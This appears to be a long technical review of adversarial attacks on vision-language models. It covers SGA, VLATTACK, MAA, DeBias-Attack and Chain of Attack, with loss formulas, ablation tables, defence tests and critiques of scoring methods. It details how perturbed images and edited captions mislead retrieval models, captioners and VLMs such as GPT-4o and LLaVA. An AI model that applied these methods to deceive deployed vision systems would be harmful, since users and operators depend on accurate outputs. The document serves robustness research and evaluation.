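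The ranks on ALBEF itself are better evidence that using a single caption gives uneven results, because they don't involve transfer. After Co-Attack, an image's worst-placed caption was at about rank 2,400 and its best-placed one at about rank 600. The attack affected some captions much more than others, though even rank 600 is far from first.

### Which parts of SGA matter

SGA differs from Co-Attack in its captions, image sizes and third step, and any of these could explain its better results. Lu and colleagues varied them one at a time, again transferring attacks from ALBEF to TCL.

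| Version of SGA | Text retrieval, ASR % | Image retrieval, ASR % |
|---|---|---|
| Five sizes, five captions | 45.94 | 55.21 |
| Five sizes, one caption | 40.04 | 51.14 |
| One size, five captions | 34.04 | 44.12 |
| Order reversed: image, text, image | 45.84 | 56.45 |
| Longer chain: text, image, text, image, text | 48.37 | 57.19 |

Resizing the images, which does not involve text, contributes about twelve points in text retrieval, and the extra captions contribute about six. A second caption provides nearly all of the gain from captions, reaching 45.52 percent. The captions gave the method its name, but their effect is modest.

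The order of the steps hardly matters. A longer chain adds about three points but, according to Lu and colleagues, doubles the computation. The gain is some evidence that chaining helps, although the longer chain also takes more steps on the image.

None of these runs tests SGA without the chain. A control for chaining would keep all five sizes and captions, but push the image away from the original captions and edit the words against the original image. There is also no run with one size and one caption. If the two losses add up, that run would reach about 28 percent, still 13 points above Co-Attack, and the ablations don't show where those points come from. SGA's advantage on TCL is well established, but how much of it comes from chaining is unknown.

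### VLATTACK's alternating search

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the missing control, though with an easier victim. The attacker has a public pre-trained model and wants to mislead a version of it that someone else has fine-tuned for a task such as answering questions about images. The attack first changes only the image, pushing the features in every block of the model away from their original values. If the model's answer doesn't change, the attack uses BERT-Attack to change only the words. If that also fails, it alternates between text and image, taking the altered questions one at a time, starting with those closest in meaning to the original, and updating the image for a few steps with each question as input.

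In VLATTACK, the attacker queries the victim model after each stage to check whether its answer has changed. VLATTACK is therefore not a pure transfer attack, and its success rates are not comparable with SGA's.

On a standard question-answering dataset, the full attack changed ViLT's answers in 78.05 percent of cases, compared with 65.20 percent for the image stage alone and 17.24 percent for the word stage alone. On BLIP, the full attack reached 48.78 percent, the image stage 25.04 percent and the word stage 21.04 percent. Perturbing images mattered more here than in retrieval, probably because the surrogate was so similar to the victim model and the questions averaged only about six words.

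For their control, Yin and colleagues paired the finished image with each altered question in turn, without updating the image again. On the four combinations of model and task that they plotted, the control did better than using the image and word stages alone but worse than alternating. The result supports chaining, but the alternating version gets more attempts per question than the control because it can query the victim both before and after each image update, stopping at the first success.

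Many of the changed answers counted in the 78.05 percent success rate were probably still acceptable, judging by the human check in the same paper. Crowdworkers saw 650 of the original images and questions with the answers ViLT gave after the attack. They judged 287 answers (44 percent) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct.

### MAA, a stronger attack without a chain

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) returned to retrieval with *MAA*, which does not chain its text and image steps. It pushes the image away from its original captions, and the image's features at many layers away from those of the clean image. BERT-Attack edits the words separately, against the original image and caption. Its main new element is a crop that slides across an enlarged copy of the image, which exposes the surrogate to small details and to the areas where its patches normally meet.

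With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and ε = 4, MAA beat SGA on every victim model below. The figures are for text retrieval, in percent.

| Victim | Captions only | SGA, image only | SGA, both | MAA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24.79 | 15.58 | 32.14 | 54.36 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 30.27 | 15.33 | 44.01 | 73.05 |
| ALBEF | 9.18 | 5.11 | 14.86 | 31.80 |
| TCL | 9.59 | 7.06 | 16.26 | 41.10 |

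Perturbed captions alone did better than SGA's perturbed images alone on all four victim models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word edits transfer well because most of these models share a text encoder. If so, the attacker has near white-box access to the text side, which makes the high attack success rate on "unseen" models less surprising.

Most of the gain from MAA's images comes from the crops. Without them, ASR on CLIP ViT-L/14 fell to 25.47 percent, barely above the rate for captions alone. But MAA's advantage depends on the surrogate. Transferring from ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, it reached 39.14 percent, compared with 38.65 for SGA. An attacker can still match or beat SGA without passing information back and forth between image and text.

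### Correcting for the surrogate's bias

DeBias-Attack, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, alternates between image and text more often than SGA. After each of its eight image steps, it replaces one word of the caption, scoring the candidates against both the original image and the newly altered one.

Its main idea is a correction to the image gradient. Alongside the real attack, it trains a second perturbation on an almost featureless picture, the average of all images in the dataset plus a little noise. A perturbation that works on such a picture presumably exploits the surrogate more than the content of any photograph. If g is the gradient of the real attack and r is the gradient from this reference perturbation, the corrected direction is

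d = g − β · [max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖²] · r.

With β = 1, this would remove the entire component of g along r. Yu and colleagues use β = 0.9 and make no correction when the two gradients point in opposing directions. They then add d to the current gradient of the final perturbation and take the sign, as in PGD, so the correction changes the update only at pixels where it reverses the sign of that sum.

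With ALBEF as the surrogate and ε = 8, the correction raised text-retrieval ASR on CLIP-ViT from 56.93 to 70.06 percent. On TCL, ASR fell slightly, from 93.26 to 91.89 percent. This fits the idea of surrogate-specific bias, since TCL is closely related to ALBEF and any bias they share helps an attack transfer between them. However, the main results list 97.68 percent for TCL under what appear to be the same settings. Two earlier attacks scored about 96 percent, so it is unclear whether DeBias-Attack beats them on TCL.

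A larger perturbation budget helps SGA little on CLIP-ViT, the less similar model. At ε = 2, Lu and colleagues measured 45.42 percent on TCL and 33.38 percent on CLIP-ViT. At ε = 8, Yu and colleagues measured 87.42 and 37.05 percent. In their experiments, perturbing only the captions gave 29.61 percent on CLIP-ViT, almost the same as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison is probably fair.

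Yu and colleagues did not test DeBias-Attack without its alternation, so their results support the gradient correction but not the chain. They tested two lightweight defences, random image transformations and automatic grammar correction, and neither lowered ASR by more than about four points.

### When the attacker controls only the image

The user of a VLM normally writes the question, so an attacker who supplies an image can't edit the text. SGA's third step then has no purpose, and its first is of doubtful value. In retrieval, pushing the image away from the altered captions makes sense because the victim model will compare the image with them. A VLM user's question contains none of those edits, so pushing the image away from the original captions seems at least as reasonable.

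Using several captions and several image sizes improves transfer even when only the image is altered, but the benefit is small except on models closely related to the surrogate. When Lu and colleagues tested image-only attacks generated on ALBEF, SGA's text-retrieval attack success rate was 21.18 percent on TCL, a close relative of ALBEF, compared with 4.64 percent for Co-Attack. On CLIP-ViT, the rates were 10.92 percent for SGA and 7.24 percent for Co-Attack.

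Captioning is a more relevant test, since the victim receives only an image and writes text. Three of the papers attacked the captioner BLIP with images computed on ALBEF and measured CIDEr, which scores how closely generated captions match human ones. Lu and colleagues found that SGA lowered the score from 133.3 to 116.0 and Co-Attack only to 125.5. With twice the budget, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. Co-Attack lowered the score from 131.4 to 112.7 and SGA only to 129.0, while MAA lowered it to 84.0. Yu and colleagues measured 91.2 for SGA with a budget of 8. SGA would be unlikely to weaken when its budget doubles and then recover at 8, so the 129.0 score may reflect a difference in implementation. Published results conflict on whether SGA or Co-Attack is better at misleading a captioner.

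The difference between Co-Attack and SGA disappears on large VLMs. Zhang and colleagues gave adversarial images computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 to MiniGPT-4 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then used CLIP text encoders to measure how similar the answers were to those for the clean images. Co-Attack and SGA scored 0.811 and 0.810 in one test, and both scored 0.834 in the other. MAA did slightly more damage, at 0.793 and 0.821, but answers about unrelated images scored only 0.406 and 0.441. Zhang and colleagues call attacks on large models an open challenge. Their results may overstate the effect of the attacks, because these models' answers vary from run to run and there is no score for two answers about the same clean image.

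Yu and colleagues report higher numbers, but these are hard to interpret. Their adversarial images, computed on ALBEF, succeeded 10.50 percent of the time on BLIP-2, 30.80 percent on Qwen2-VL and 62 to 68 percent on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5. An attack counts as a success if the CLIP similarity between image and description falls below the average for clean images. Roughly half of all clean images would normally meet that criterion, so the rates of 62 to 68 percent are less impressive than they look, and 10.50 percent is hard to explain. Yu and colleagues give no success rate for clean images.

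They also average ASR over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40 to show that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. This average nearly restates the mean similarity. For BLIP-2, the mean similarity of 0.2973 implies an average ASR of (0.40 − 0.2973) / 0.20, or 51.4 percent, and the reported figure is 51.29 percent.

In the more informative image-by-image comparison, which leaves out ties, DeBias-Attack produced a lower similarity than SA-AET, an earlier attack, on 603 of 855 images with BLIP-2 and 634 of 988 with Qwen2-VL. DeBias-Attack is the stronger attack on these VLMs, but the comparison does not show how often either attack made the description wrong.

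## Chain of Attack, which updates a caption at every step

Chain of Attack is a targeted attack that changes only the image, whereas Co-Attack and SGA also change the text. At every PGD step, it captions the current adversarial image and uses that caption to compute the update. Xie and colleagues argue that earlier transfer attacks neglected the correspondence between images and text, and they report higher CLIP scores than MF-ii on all five of their victim models. Another group later found a much smaller advantage, and in the published formulas, the captions have less influence than the attack's name suggests.

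### Preparing a clean pair and a target pair

The attacker represents both the starting point and the goal as an image with a caption. The starting image is the clean photograph x, and a public captioner generates its caption c₀. The target caption c is taken at random from COCO, as in AttackVLM, and Stable Diffusion generates the matching image G(c).

Before this, GPT-4 shortens the target caption to its main objects and actions. In one example, a sentence about a girl taking a tennis lesson to learn how to play becomes "A little girl taking tennis lesson", because her reason for taking the lesson isn't visible. A short caption is probably also easier for a victim model to match. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they score answers against the shortened or original captions.

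The surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/16, embeds all four items. With f as its image encoder and e as its text encoder, the attacker fuses each pair into one vector:

T = α · f(G(c)) + (1 − α) · e(c)  (target pair)

C = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · e(c₀)  (clean pair)

The attack then scales both vectors to length 1. The weight α sets the image's share of T, which equals the MF-ii target at α = 1 and the MF-it target at α = 0.

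Fusing may reduce how much the modality gap harms MF-it. By the earlier estimate, an average image sits at −0.39 along the direction g from CLIP's images to its captions, and an average caption at 0.43. Fusing the two with α = 0.5 gives 0.02. The fused target therefore hardly pulls the image towards the captions' side of the gap, though it still contains information from the caption.

### One step of the chain

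The attack runs for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of ε = 8. At step k, the image is xₖ, and the attacker does the following:

1. The captioner ClipCap writes a caption cₖ for xₖ.
2. The surrogate embeds the image and the caption, and the attacker fuses them with the same weight: Aₖ = α · f(xₖ) + (1 − α) · e(cₖ).
3. The attacker compares Aₖ with both prepared pairs. Xie and colleagues call this Targeted Contrastive Matching: L = max(T · Aₖ − β · (C · Aₖ) + γ, 0).
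4. The attacker takes one PGD step to raise L, with a step size of 1.

The first term of L pulls the image towards the target pair, and the second pushes it away from the clean pair. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push. The second term is untargeted, so the attack partly rewards any change in meaning, even if it doesn't bring the image closer to the target.

The margin γ is a constant, so it affects the gradient only by determining when L falls to zero. Xie and colleagues write this loss inconsistently. Their equation puts bars around the difference between the two similarities, as in an absolute value, but their pseudocode omits them.

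The experiments probably didn't use either version exactly as written. Chain of Attack reports good results for β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. Average CLIP similarities measured by Liang and colleagues suggest that two unrelated pairs should have a fused similarity of about 0.5. Aₖ is still close to C at the start, so the loss in the pseudocode is max(0.5 − 0.9 + 0.1, 0) = 0. The gradient is then also zero, and the image never changes. With an absolute value, PGD would increase |0.5 − 0.9| by making the difference more negative, which moves the image away from the target. The results would make sense if PGD maximised T · Aₖ − β · (C · Aₖ), so the calculations below use that form.

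### From a stingray to a teddy bear

In one example from Xie and colleagues, the clean photograph shows a stingray-like animal on the ocean floor, and the target caption describes a teddy bear in a toy bathtub with a rubber duck. They show four captions from intermediate steps, each with its CLIP similarity to the target caption on a scale of 100.

| Caption of the current image | Similarity to target |
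|---|---|
| A fish swims through the shallow waters. | 48.3 |
| A stuffed bear is sitting in the water. | 73.8 |
| Bear in the bathtub with a blue towel. | 75.4 |
| Bear in the bathtub with a glass of water. | 79.1 |

The second caption combines the bear from the target with the water from the photograph. When Xie and colleagues gave the finished image to three victim models, all three described a teddy bear in a bathtub, and none mentioned the duck.

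The sequence of captions does not show that they guided the changes to the image, which they could do only by changing the gradient. An attacker could run MF-ii, caption the image every few steps and probably get a similar sequence, because any successful attack has to move from the original image's description to the target's.

The intermediate captions are also sometimes wrong. In another example, the captions for a photograph gradually change from describing chickens to describing a vase of flowers. One intermediate caption is "A girl with flowers", although there is no girl in either the clean or the target caption.

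### How a caption can change the gradient

Xie and colleagues do not analyse how the caption affects the gradient. The calculation here is not in their paper but follows from their formulas.

A tiny change to a pixel either leaves the words ClipCap produces the same or abruptly replaces some of them. No gradient passes through the words, so PGD treats e(cₖ) as a constant. The caption can affect the update only if this constant changes how the objective depends on the image embedding.

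Let v = f(xₖ) be the image embedding, w = e(cₖ) the caption embedding and t = T − βC the combined target. Algorithm 1 in the paper uses a plain dot product:

t · Aₖ = α · (t · v) + (1 − α) · (t · w).

The first term does not contain the caption, and PGD treats the second as a constant. The factor α only rescales the gradient, and the sign function removes that scaling. In this version, Chain of Attack is plain PGD towards the fixed vector t. It is not chained, because removing ClipCap would not change the resulting image.

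The pseudocode differs from Algorithm 1 in one important respect. It scales Aₖ to length 1 before comparing it with the two pairs. Let n be the length of Aₖ before scaling, Â the scaled vector, and s = t · Â the value of the objective. PGD can now raise the objective only by turning Â, and the caption helps determine where Â already points. The direction of fastest increase is

t − s · Â.

For example, suppose the target pair is (1, 0, 0), the clean pair is (0, 1, 0), and α = β = 0.5. The combined target t is then (1, −0.5, 0). The image embedding is still (0, 1, 0).

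| Caption embedding | Â | s | Direction of fastest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), matching the clean pair | (0, 1, 0) | −0.50 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1), describing something else | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | −0.35 | (1, −0.25, 0.25) |

The new caption turns the direction by about 19 degrees. The pseudocode also scales the image embedding to length 1, so a movement along v has no effect. Removing the component along v leaves (1, 0, 0.25) and reduces the turn to about 14 degrees. If the encoder mapped directions in its embedding space to pixel gradients roughly at random, a 14-degree turn would reverse the sign for 14/180, or about 8 percent, of the pixel values. The rest would move as they would have without the new caption.

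With both vectors scaled, each step is equivalent to a plain PGD step towards a moving target:

tₖ = t − μ · w, where μ = (1 − α) · s / n.

The attack is chained because the target at each step depends on a caption of the current image. Early in the attack, the image is much closer to the clean pair than to the target, so s is negative and the update moves the image slightly towards what the caption describes. Once s is positive, the update moves the image away from it.

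Moving away from the caption can be useful if the caption already covers part of the target. Suppose that "teddy bear" and "bathtub" are perpendicular directions and the target, (0.71, 0.71, 0), is an equal mix of the two. Let β = 0 and keep the image embedding at (0, 0, 1), which represents a stingray. If the caption also describes a stingray, the update moves the image equally towards both parts of the target. If the caption already mentions a teddy bear, with embedding (1, 0, 0), the update becomes (0.35, 0.71, 0), which moves the image twice as far towards the bathtub as towards the teddy bear. The same mechanism would push the image away from a mistaken detail, such as the girl with the flowers.

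The effect is probably modest. With α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and the average similarities used above, s starts at roughly 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.13, which gives μ ≈ −0.1. If Aₖ later reaches a similarity of 0.8 with the target pair and 0.5 with the clean pair, s rises to 0.45 and μ to about 0.3. The fixed part, t, has a length of about 0.9 throughout.

Captions could also help for a reason unrelated to their content. All captions lie on the text side of the modality gap, so subtracting any caption's embedding pushes the image embedding back towards the image side. Sawai and Zhou improved a caption-based attack on ClipCap with a penalty that pushed in that direction. If this is how the chain helps, a random caption at each step would work nearly as well as a new description of the image. Xie and colleagues do not report testing random captions.

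### Which parts raise the score

Xie and colleagues added the parts of their attack one at a time on UniDiffuser. The targeted ASR comes from a GPT-4 judge.

| Version | CLIP score | Targeted ASR, % |
|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| With fused embeddings | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| With a new caption at each step | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| With the push away from the clean pair | 75.2 | 94.2 |

The caption chain adds the most to the CLIP score, 2.5 points, but only 1.1 points to the ASR. The push away from the clean pair adds 1.4 points to the CLIP score and 2.5 to the ASR. These results all come from one victim model, and Xie and colleagues give no error bars. If they tested 1,000 images, a success rate near 90 percent would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. That is nearly as large as the chain's 1.1-point effect on the ASR, although testing every version on the same images would make the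 comparison somewhat more precise.

The paper also doesn't specify what, if anything, the second version uses as the adversarial image's caption. If it keeps the clean caption throughout, the next row isolates the effect of updating the caption. If it uses no caption, the next row shows the combined effect of adding a caption and updating it.

The number of PGD steps affects the score more than any single part of the attack. Clean images scored 40.2, while the complete attack scored 61.8 after 10 steps, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100. The last 50 steps added 1.5 points, about as much as using fused embeddings or pushing away from the clean pair.

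Each step is also slow, because ClipCap has to generate a caption. In the SGHA-Attack experiments, Wang, Luo and colleagues measured 0.183 seconds per step on an A100 graphics card, compared with 0.029 for MF-ii. Chain of Attack therefore completes about 16 steps in the time MF-ii takes for 100. Its score at that point would be between the 61.8 for 10 steps and the 73.7 for 50, probably below MF-ii's 70.0, although the chain may lead to a better final image.

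The UniDiffuser scores that Chain of Attack reports for clean images, MF-it and MF-ii match those that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023 to the last digit on all five CLIP text encoders. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce every digit, so Xie and colleagues probably reused the earlier scores or the earlier answers. The 1.3-point gain from fused embeddings may therefore include the effect of a different surrogate, different images or the shortened target captions.

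### CLIP scores and the choice of α

The best α was different for each victim model in the comparison, and the headline scores use each victim's best α. The supplement gives the scores for α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on four of the five victims, so readers can see what a fixed α would have achieved on those four.

| Victim | Clean image | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack, best α | Chain of Attack, α = 0.5 |
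|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 82.3 (α = 0.1) | 80.6 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 67.2 (α = 0.7) | 66.8 |
| UniDiffuser | 40.2 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 75.2 (α = 0.3) | 74.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 (α = 0.5) | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 44.3 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.8 (α not given) | not given |

Choosing α from the scores on a victim requires the victim's answers, which a transfer attacker doesn't have. But this choice explains little of Chain of Attack's lead over MF-ii. With α fixed at 0.5, Chain of Attack still scores 1.0 to 5.2 points higher on all four models. An α of 0.5 is also a reasonable choice without the victim's answers, because it has the highest average score on the other three models, whichever of the four is the victim.

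On ViECap, MF-it is the stronger baseline, and Chain of Attack leads it by 3.6 points at α = 0.5. ViECap's training used only text, which may explain why MF-it scores well there and why Chain of Attack works best with a target made almost entirely of captions. Giving captions more weight lowers the attack's score on SmallCap, a small captioner that looks up similar captions before it writes. The score falls to 63.8 at α = 0.3 and 59.2 at α = 0.1, both below MF-ii.

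These differences show that text can help, but a smaller α gives more weight to both the fixed target caption and the changing caption of the adversarial image, so the benefit could come entirely from the fixed caption. By the formulas above, the plain dot product T · v is a weighted sum of the MF-ii and MF-it objectives, and an attacker can maximise that sum without a captioner.

The other two settings, β and γ, matter less. Across four combinations of them, no victim model's score changed by more than 1.3 points. Xie and colleagues chose these settings by grid search.

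The result for the smaller LLaVA model looks doubtful. Its score is 48.7 at α = 0.5 but only 46.2 at 0.3 and 45.7 at 0.7, a sharp peak that the other models lack. The five scores behind the 48.7 are also identical to those listed for GPT-4o, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake. The neighbouring values of α suggest a lead over MF-ii of about one point, similar to the 0.6 points on the larger LLaVA model.

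When Xie and colleagues raised the budget ε from 8 to 32, the CLIP score rose by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on the victim. The budget may matter more below 8. In their one illustrated example, UniDiffuser still described a bird at ε = 2 and ε = 4 but described people walking in a park at ε = 8. A larger budget lets PGD optimize further against the surrogate, but apparently doesn't help it find patterns that the surrogate shares with these victims.

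Xie and colleagues also compare Chain of Attack with AttackVLM's query-based method, MF-ii followed by MF-tt. On UniDiffuser, Chain of Attack scored 75.2 and the query-based method 74.3. This is a good result for an attack that doesn't query the victim once α is fixed. At α = 0.5, Chain of Attack scored 74.9, still slightly above the query-based method. On LLaVA, the query-based method has a large advantage. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it raised the score by 15.4 points over clean images, while Chain of Attack raised it by 1.5 points on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a newer version of the model.

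Two further tests on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA measure only whether answers become wrong. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, accuracy fell from 67.0 percent on clean images to 42.0 with MF-ii and 33.0 with Chain of Attack. On ImageNet classification, it fell from 97.6 percent to 41.7 with MF-ii and 39.4 with Chain of Attack. The classification results are hard to reconcile with the captioning results, where the judge counted LLaVA as misled in only 6.9 percent of cases with MF-ii and 24.3 percent with Chain of Attack. Naming the exact class is harder than giving a roughly correct description, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

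### Results from a second group

Wang, Luo and colleagues also included Chain of Attack in their comparison of MF-ii and MF-it, with the same budget and number of steps. They used 1,000 image-caption pairs and the same type of GPT-4 judge as Xie and colleagues. The table gives CLIP scores on a scale of 100 and two success rates as percentages. The "misled" rate also counts answers that match neither the photograph nor the target.

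| Victim | CLIP score, MF-ii | CLIP score, Chain of Attack | Targeted, MF-ii | Targeted, Chain of Attack | Misled, MF-ii | Misled, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 69.7 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.9 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
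| LLaVA | 58.5 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 42.4 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 39.2 | 38.1 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 49.9 | 60.3 |

Chain of Attack's 5.2-point lead on UniDiffuser shrinks to 0.1. On the other five models, it reaches the target less often than MF-ii, although it misleads all six slightly more often. This fits the objective, which rewards moving away from the clean pair even when the change doesn't lead to the target.

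Wang, Luo and colleagues were proposing a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune Chain of Attack carefully, and they do not report which α they used. A poor choice could lower the score by several points, as the SmallCap results show. But it would have to lower the UniDiffuser score by about five points to hide the original lead, and in the first paper no value of α between 0.1 and 0.9 brought the score on that model below 71.2.

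The LLaVA success rates are much higher than in the first paper, where Chain of Attack reached the target in 12.3 percent of cases on the 13-billion-parameter model. As with the earlier MF-ii results, this is probably because the surrogate was closer to the victim. For their own attack, Wang, Luo and colleagues list layer settings for three sizes of encoder, which match those in UniDiffuser, LLaVA and BLIP-2, whereas Xie and colleagues used the same small CLIP model for every victim. The captions may help more when the surrogate is a poor match, but that would not explain the UniDiffuser result.

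An ablation of SGHA-Attack comes close to the control missing from the Chain of Attack paper. It combines a fixed target caption with five generated pictures of the target, without captioning the adversarial image or using intermediate layers. This version reached the target in 83.2 percent of cases on UniDiffuser, 83.3 on BLIP-2 and 66.1 on LLaVA, compared with 73.2, 80.2 and 42.4 percent for Chain of Attack. The extra pictures give it an advantage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chain. It does show that an attacker can combine text and images more effectively than Chain of Attack does without updating a caption.

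### Noise and compression

Xie and colleagues tested how fragile their adversarial images are by adding Gaussian noise to two of them and captioning the results with UniDiffuser. In one example, the photograph shows a person with a large carp and the target is a man flying a kite in a park. The standard deviations below assume pixel values between 0 and 1, and the second column converts them to the 0–255 scale.

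| Standard deviation | On the 0–255 scale | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A man is flying a kite in a park. |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | A man flying a dragon through a green lawn. |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | A man holding a kite in the grass. |
| 0.025 | 6.4 | A man holding a fish in the grass. |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | A man holding a large fish in the grass. |

The fish reappears in the caption when the noise is about as large as the perturbation, but the grass from the target remains, so the caption mixes the two scenes. In the other example, the photograph shows a small bird and the target is a young man with a skateboard on a brick wall. At the highest noise level, UniDiffuser describes a squirrel hanging from a brick wall, which is wrong for both scenes.

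The changes at the lowest noise levels probably mean little. Noise of 0.03 on the 0–255 scale would disappear if someone saved the image in an ordinary format, and UniDiffuser's captions can vary from run to run anyway.

The reason the larger noise works is less obvious. By the earlier linear estimate, random noise of this size barely shifts an embedding, so the kite should remain. The noise must therefore change how the encoder responds to the perturbation, perhaps by masking the fine patterns the attack relies on. Two images are too few to tell how often this happens, and Xie and colleagues do not test MF-ii images in the same way.

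Wang, Luo and colleagues ran larger tests of related defences. They compressed the images as JPEGs at quality 75, or cleaned them with DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. The table gives the targeted ASR in percent.

| Victim | JPEG, MF-ii | JPEG, Chain of Attack | DiffPure, MF-ii | DiffPure, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 51.2 | 56.8 | 13.2 | 20.3 |
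| BLIP-2 | 12.4 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.6 | 15.7 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8.9 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA | 11.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

JPEG compression reduces the success rate of both attacks on BLIP-2 from about 80 percent to about 15 percent or less. After compression, UniDiffuser is much more vulnerable than BLIP-2, but DiffPure lowers the success rate on UniDiffuser too, to 20.3 percent or less.

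Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that Chain of Attack produces high-frequency noise that image processing easily smooths away. Their results do not show that it is more vulnerable to this than MF-ii. Chain of Attack does better than MF-ii on four of the six models after JPEG compression and on all six after DiffPure, including several where it did worse on unprocessed images. These are its most favourable results in their tests, but neither paper tests which part of the attack is responsible.

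## How success at producing a target description is scored

Chain of Attack's result on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 depends heavily on the scoring method. The paper's GPT-4 judge gave a targeted success rate of 12.3 percent, but the judge's scoring formula suggests that only about 0.3 percent of the answers described the target. Retrieval attacks avoid this problem because success depends on the victim model's ranking, and attacks meant to produce toxic text need a different kind of scorer. When the goal is a target description, researchers have to decide how closely free text must match it to count as a success.

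### One answer under four measures

In one example from Xie and colleagues, the clean photograph shows chickens in a grassy enclosure, and the target caption is "A close up of a vase with flowers." UniDiffuser produced the target caption exactly. SmallCap produced "A picture of flowers on a table", which some people would count as a success and others as a near miss.

| Measure | What it compares with the answer | Result for SmallCap's answer |
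|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | The target caption | 76.6 out of 100 |
| Keyword matching rate | Keywords for the target image | 1 of 3, if the keywords are "vase", "flowers" and "close-up" |
| Graded verdict | The target caption and the original caption | 1 or 0.5 |
| Similarity with a cut-off | The victim's own caption of the target image | About 0.6, a success at a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5 but not at 0.8 |

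Only the CLIP score comes from the paper. The other three results are estimates based on the published scoring rules.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced the keyword matching rate together with an attack called M-Attack. They labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checked the victim model's answer for each keyword or a phrase with a similar meaning. The paper counts successes at three levels, which require matching at least a quarter, at least half or all of the keywords. SmallCap's answer would pass only the first. The paper describes that level as at least one matching keyword, but this holds only for images with up to four keywords, since one match out of five is a rate of 0.2, below the required 0.25.

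Li and colleagues also use a similarity score. The victim captions both the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rates how similar the two captions are, from 0 to 1. Because the victim writes both captions, differences in style matter less than they do with a human-written reference. But the reference differs between victims, and a vague caption of the target image may be easier to match.

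### Why unrelated captions score above 40 on CLIP

The victim models' answers to clean images are unrelated to the randomly chosen targets but still score about 40 to 48, depending on the model.

The main reason is the narrow region that captions occupy in CLIP's embedding space. Each caption embedding u is then the sum of a part m that all captions share and a part r that is specific to the caption and averages to zero. For two unrelated captions,

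u · u′ = m · m + m · r′ + r · m + r · r′.

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves the squared length of m. For embeddings of length 1, a baseline of 0.42 requires a shared part of length 0.65. The caption similarities that Liang and colleagues measured imply a slightly longer shared part, about 0.71.

Some of this shared part probably reflects real similarities, since the captions are all short English descriptions of photographs. SmallCap may have the highest baseline, 48.1, because its style is close to that of the COCO target captions. If so, an attack could raise the score just by making a victim model's answers shorter and plainer, without adding anything from the target.

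The baseline also depends on the encoder. Xie and colleagues report a score of 48.1 for the smaller LLaVA model's answers to clean images with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, and 33.7 with that of ViT-L/14. Their headline score is an average over five encoders, so a score from only one of them could be very different for the same answers.

A simple correction is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain:

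(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

For Chain of Attack, this gives 59 percent on UniDiffuser and 3 percent on the larger LLaVA model. These are not success rates, because different numbers of successes can produce the same average. Suppose 100 answers each score 44 at first. If five become perfect matches, scoring 100, and the rest stay the same, the average rises to 46.8. It also rises to 46.8 if every answer gains 2.8 points and none describes the target.

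There is also no obvious score above which an individual answer counts as a success. In the example with the chickens, the caption "Rooster in the garden" from an early step of the attack scores 60.5 against the vase of flowers. "A girl with flowers" scores 74.6, only two points below SmallCap's answer.

### Chain of Attack's judge

Xie and colleagues criticised the CLIP score because a gain of a few points doesn't show whether an attack worked. They gave GPT-4 the original caption, the target caption and the victim's answer, and asked it for one of three scores:

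- 1 if the answer matches the target.
- 0.5 if the answer is unrelated to both captions.
- 0 if the answer still matches the original.

Their formula for the attack success rate is the mean of these scores. If none of 100 answers matches the target but 24 are unrelated to both captions, the mean is 12 percent.

The paper's results have a "Target" column and a "Fool" column. Fool is the share of answers that score above 0. If Target is the mean, the two columns are enough to work out how many answers scored 1. Let a be the share that scored 1 and b the share that scored 0.5. Then

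T = a + b/2 and F = a + b, so a = 2T − F.

The table applies this to Chain of Attack and, in the last column, to MF-ii. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | Target (T) | Fool (F) | Strict success, 2T − F | Strict success, MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 67.4 |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| SmallCap | 56.8 | 66.5 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
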